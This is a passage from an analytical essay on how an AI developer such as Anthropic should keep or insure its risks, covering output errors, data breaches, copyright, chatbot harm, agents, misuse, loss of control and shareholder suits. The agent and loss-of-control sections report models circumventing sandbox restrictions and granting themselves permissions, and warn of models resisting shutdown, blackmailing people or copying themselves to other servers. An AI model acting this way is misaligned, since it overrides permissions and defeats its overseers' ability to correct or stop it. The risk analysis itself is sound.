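A large developer should keep the thousands of small losses caused by its model's wrong answers, because it can predict and afford them. The developer knows best how often its model is wrong, and a customer can often prove a particular mistake. Insurers also cover such errors. Munich Re has insured companies against a gradual decline in a model's performance since 2018, according to Leung and colleagues. But a large developer has little reason to buy this cover, except perhaps a modest policy so that an outsider tests the model.

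In practice, though, developers pass most of these losses to their customers through liability caps. A developer whose liability is capped at a year's fees keeps little of the risk. A better contract would make the developer pay the first part of the loss, up to a meaningful amount, when its model ignores clear instructions.

Developers have reason to worry that a single fault could bring claims from many customers at once. Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year as of September 2026, according to Khaleej Times. If it promised each of them up to $1 million, a fault that hit them all could cost $11.9 billion, about 15 percent of its yearly revenue at October's rate. It could limit this by capping its total payment for any one fault at, for example, $2 billion. Customers would still get full payment for isolated mistakes, but only partial payment when the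 claims from a shared fault exceeded the cap.

### Data breaches

Thieves who break into a developer may take customers' personal data, which many kinds of companies hold, or the model itself, which is a different kind of loss. Anthropic mentions both dangers in its filing and says that foreign governments or its own staff could be responsible, according to CBS News.

Insurers have decades of experience with stolen personal data, and the law sometimes makes the loss easy to calculate. California lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, when poor security exposes certain kinds of personal data. A breach affecting 10 million Californians could cost at least $1 billion. The developer should keep the first part of such a loss, so that it still has a financial reason to maintain good security, and insure as much of the rest as it can at a fair price.

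An insurer may misprice coverage if it treats a chatbot company like a retailer, because people tell chatbots things they would never tell a retailer. The insurer therefore has reason to examine what the developer stores and for how long. Deleting old conversations could be a cheaper way for the developer to reduce the risk, but it would also destroy evidence that an injured user might need.

The developer will probably have to keep the risk that its model is stolen. A theft could erase a lead over rivals that cost billions of dollars to build, but the developer would find it very hard to prove how much business it lost as a result.

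### Copyright in training data

#### The authors' settlement

Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a central library, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic settled before a jury could decide what it owed, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

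Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that by July authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91 percent of the books. The lawyers' fees, about $102 million, come out of the same settlement fund. The table shows how much the result depended on the amount per book.

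| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the legal minimum for ordinary infringement | $0.36 billion |
| $3,000, the settlement | $1.4 billion |
| $30,000, the usual maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

Some authors objected that $3,000 was too little. The judge replied that a verdict of many billions could have been risky for them too, because courts limit very large totals of statutory damages, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

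Anthropic paid $300 million of its book settlement in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026). Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. It is unclear from this whether insurers paid any of the rest.

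#### Whether insurance could have paid

An insurer would have had good grounds to refuse to pay for the settlement, because California doesn't let insurers pay for wilful wrongs. Anthropic knew where the files came from, and Judge Alsup called piracy of copyrighted works "inherently, irredeemably infringing," according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025).

But infringement is not always wilful, and no jury decided whether Anthropic's was. Many liability policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a final judgment has established it, so a company that settles may keep its cover. An insurer could still argue that California's rule applies whatever the policy's terms. A policy that Anthropic already held might therefore have paid some legal costs and perhaps part of the settlement, but nobody should sell a developer cover for future piracy.

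Developers should keep this risk, because they can easily avoid it. At $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books for less than $10 million, and the settlement cost it about 150 times as much.

The case for insurance is stronger when a developer obtained its data lawfully and the only question is how courts will interpret the law. *Just Take the Cash* (aicentral, 2026) points out that most of the roughly 125 active copyright cases against AI developers depend on how many copies a developer made and how it got them. Those facts don't change before trial, so an insurer's lawyers can study the evidence and may judge the likely verdict as well as the developer can. Insurers already sell cover against losing a particular lawsuit.

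However, a single appeal court ruling could decide dozens of these cases at once, which makes them hard for insurers to pool. A developer might reasonably insure one mid-sized lawsuit this way, but not the liability from all its past training.

Anthropic's settlement also left many claims open. It covers only past copying of the listed books, not the models' outputs, and some authors and publishers opted out to sue separately. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic faces claims from music publishers in the United States and four copyright cases in Canada. Claims over outputs are better suited to insurance, since a model that repeats a passage of a novel usually does so by accident.

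### Chatbot harm to users

A large developer should keep most of the risk of claims that its chatbot harmed people in distress. It knows more than anyone about how the chatbot talks to these people, and it is the only company that can change that. It's hard to prove that a conversation caused a death, and insurers disagree about which policy should pay. The developer can afford individual claims, so it should buy insurance only against a year in which claims add up to an unusually large total, for example if an update made a model encourage delusions in thousands of users.

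A developer that keeps the liability still doesn't bear the full cost of the harm. Suppose a $30 million safety improvement would prevent $60 million of harm, but victims can prove and collect only a third of their losses. The improvement would save the developer $20 million, so making it would lose the developer $10 million. Insurance wouldn't change this, because an insurer also pays only for what victims can prove. Keeping the risk gives developers a much stronger reason to improve safety if the law requires them to preserve conversations and lets families see them.

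### Unauthorized acts by agents

Anthropic has told investors that its models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given," according to Bloomberg Law. When this happens during the developer's own tests, the developer bears nearly all the responsibility, since it chose the safeguards and has the records. If it happens while a customer is running the model as an agent, the two should share the loss, because the customer may have given the agent too much access. In both cases the developer should pay a large first part of its liability itself and insure some of the rest.

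#### Splitting a loss into layers

Insurers already cover large data centers in layers, with each insurer paying only for the part of a loss between two set amounts (Wells, 2026, *Hyperscale data centres a growing but increasingly selective opportunity for re/insurers*). A developer can divide its liability the same way and choose which layers to keep.

The first layer has to be large enough to change what the developer does. Suppose better monitoring costs c a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from p₀ to p₁. If the developer pays the first R dollars of any such loss, and its premium doesn't change, the monitoring pays for itself when:

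R × (p₀ − p₁) ≥ c

If monitoring costs $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a loss from 6 percent to 2 percent, the developer's retained share of that loss, R, has to be at least $20 million / 0.04, or $500 million, for the monitoring to pay for itself. With a $5 million deductible, monitoring would save the developer only $200,000 a year on average.

The developer should also pay part of the insured layer. Otherwise, it would gain nothing by reducing the part of a loss that falls between $500 million and the insurance limit. Suppose it pays the first $500 million of a loss and a fifth of the next $600 million. Its insurers then pay at most $480 million, which is close to the most Trout expects insurers to offer against AI catastrophes. The developer also owes everything above $1.1 billion. The table shows the result for a developer that can pay anything it owes and for one that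 has only $2 billion.

| Loss | Insurers pay | Rich developer pays | Developer with $2 billion pays | Victims of the $2 billion developer go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Nothing | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million | $600 million | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $480 million | $4.52 billion | $2 billion | $2.52 billion |

The insurance makes little difference to the rich developer in a $5 billion loss, so it is worth buying mainly if the insurer inspects the developer's systems and charges less when they are safe. For the developer with $2 billion, the policy increases what victims receive by almost a quarter.

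A startup with $100 million should not keep the first $500 million of losses, because it couldn't pay them and its victims would not be fully compensated. Small companies need to keep a smaller first layer and have insurers that check them closely.

A large first layer could also discourage a developer from looking for incidents, just as premiums based on reported incidents could. Insurers could reduce this problem by paying part of the first layer when a developer finds and reports an incident itself.

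### Misuse in cyber and biological attacks

Developers know a lot about their safeguards but much less about the people trying to get around them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets worldwide. A few of the attempts succeeded, according to NDTV Profit. Intelligence agencies probably know more than Anthropic about such groups' plans, so the risk of this kind of misuse is only partly a core risk.

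Cyberattacks usually leave records, and many victims have insurance. But an insurer that pays a victim can generally sue whoever else was at fault, so the developer may face claims from insurance companies with good lawyers. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required ordinary cyber policies to exclude certain government-backed attacks, which will leave some victims without cover and with more reason to sue the developer. A developer should treat this risk much like the acts of its own agents, keeping a large first layer and insuring some of the losses above it.

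A biological attack could do far more damage than any developer or insurer could pay for, and a court might never learn how much an AI model helped the attackers. The developer should still keep as much of the liability as it can pay for, because it controls the model's safeguards. An insurance pool or a government program would have to cover the rest.

Developers could object that this makes them pay for murders that other people commit. Manufacturers usually don't pay when someone uses their product as a weapon, and a developer's safeguards might have been as good as possible. That is a fair argument for holding developers liable only when they were careless. It is weaker if lawmakers decide that victims should receive compensation even when the developer wasn't careless, because the developer earns money from the model and the victims don't.

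### Loss of control

Anthropic has warned that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to keep running, according to CBS News. The company that trained a model knows more than any outsider about the model's tendency to do this, but the company's knowledge is incomplete, and its records might be unreliable if the model could alter them. Only a few companies train such models, so an insurer can hardly pool the risk, and the largest losses would bankrupt any of these companies.

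Under the theory of core risk, the developer should keep this risk. It should certainly keep the small cases, such as a model that copies itself to another server and does little damage. It can't really keep the large ones, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

The developer should therefore first decide whether to run the risk at all. If it can't persuade independent testers that the chance of a disaster is very small, no arrangement to pay for the harm afterwards makes up for that. Governments have a strong reason to set the same limit for everyone, because a developer that waits may let a less careful rival go ahead. But that possibility doesn't help the victims of a developer that went ahead first.

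### Shareholder suits

When a developer sells shares to the public, US law lets the buyers sue if the company's registration statement was misleading, even if nobody meant to mislead them. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If a concealed problem came to light and the price fell to $63, the buyers could in theory claim up to $20 a share, or $19.6 billion. Companies usually settle such suits for a small fraction of the maximum.

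The developer knows better than anyone whether its public statements are true, but it earns no return for making false ones, so liability for them isn't a core business risk. Share prices and public statements are easy to check, and insurers can pool suits over false statements because thousands of companies face them. These factors favor insurance. The case is strong for covering the personal losses of directors and executives, who can't spread the risk as shareholders can.

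Insuring the company's own payments is less useful. When a company compensates its shareholders, many of the recipients still own shares, so they are partly paying themselves. Buying insurance adds the insurer's costs and profit. But shareholder suits often follow accidents, so the developer may have to pay when it is already short of cash. A company that can't easily raise more money has a better reason to buy this cover than Anthropic does.

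A developer should also check what its policy excludes. Bloomberg Law warns that ordinary exclusions, such as those for bodily injury or cyber incidents, could affect AI claims under directors' and officers' policies. If shareholders sued over a company's handling of a series of chatbot deaths, the insurer might argue that their claim arose from bodily injury. Before signing, the company can ask the insurer to exempt shareholder suits from the exclusion.

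### Where shareholders and victims disagree

The best choice for a developer's shareholders can be bad for the people its products hurt:

| Risk | Best for shareholders | Best for victims |
|---|---|---|
| Data center damage, interest rates, currencies | Insure or hedge what is cheap | Little at stake |
| Output errors | Let customers bear most losses | Developer pays the first part |
| Data breaches | Keep a first layer and insure above it | The same, with higher limits |
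| Training data | Keep it and buy the data lawfully | The same, if the developer can pay |
| Chatbot harm | Keep it and insure against a very bad year | The same, with records that families can use |
| Acts of agents | Make customers bear what they will accept | Developer keeps a large first layer, with insurance above it |
| Biological attacks, loss of control | Buy little cover beyond the company's own assets | Compulsory cover, with a pool or government behind it |
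| Shareholder suits | Insure directors, keep most of the rest | Keep the company's money available for injured people |

The two columns mostly agree when victims can prove their losses and the developer can pay them, as with the authors. They differ most over catastrophes, because insurance for harm beyond a developer's assets helps victims but not shareholders.

This assumes that shareholders care only about the developer. Many also own shares in hundreds of other companies, which a disaster would hurt. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion loses $100 million a year, on average, if it pays for a precaution against a $100 billion disaster. But it also prevents an expected $800 million a year of harm that it could not pay for. If more than an eighth of that harm would fall on other companies that the same shareholders own in similar proportions, they should want the precaution.

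Diversified shareholders may not make the decision. According to thezvi, a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters. Founders usually have much of their wealth in one company, so an accident elsewhere in the economy costs them less than it costs a diversified shareholder. They therefore have less financial reason to take the precaution, though they may still take it because they care about the harm.
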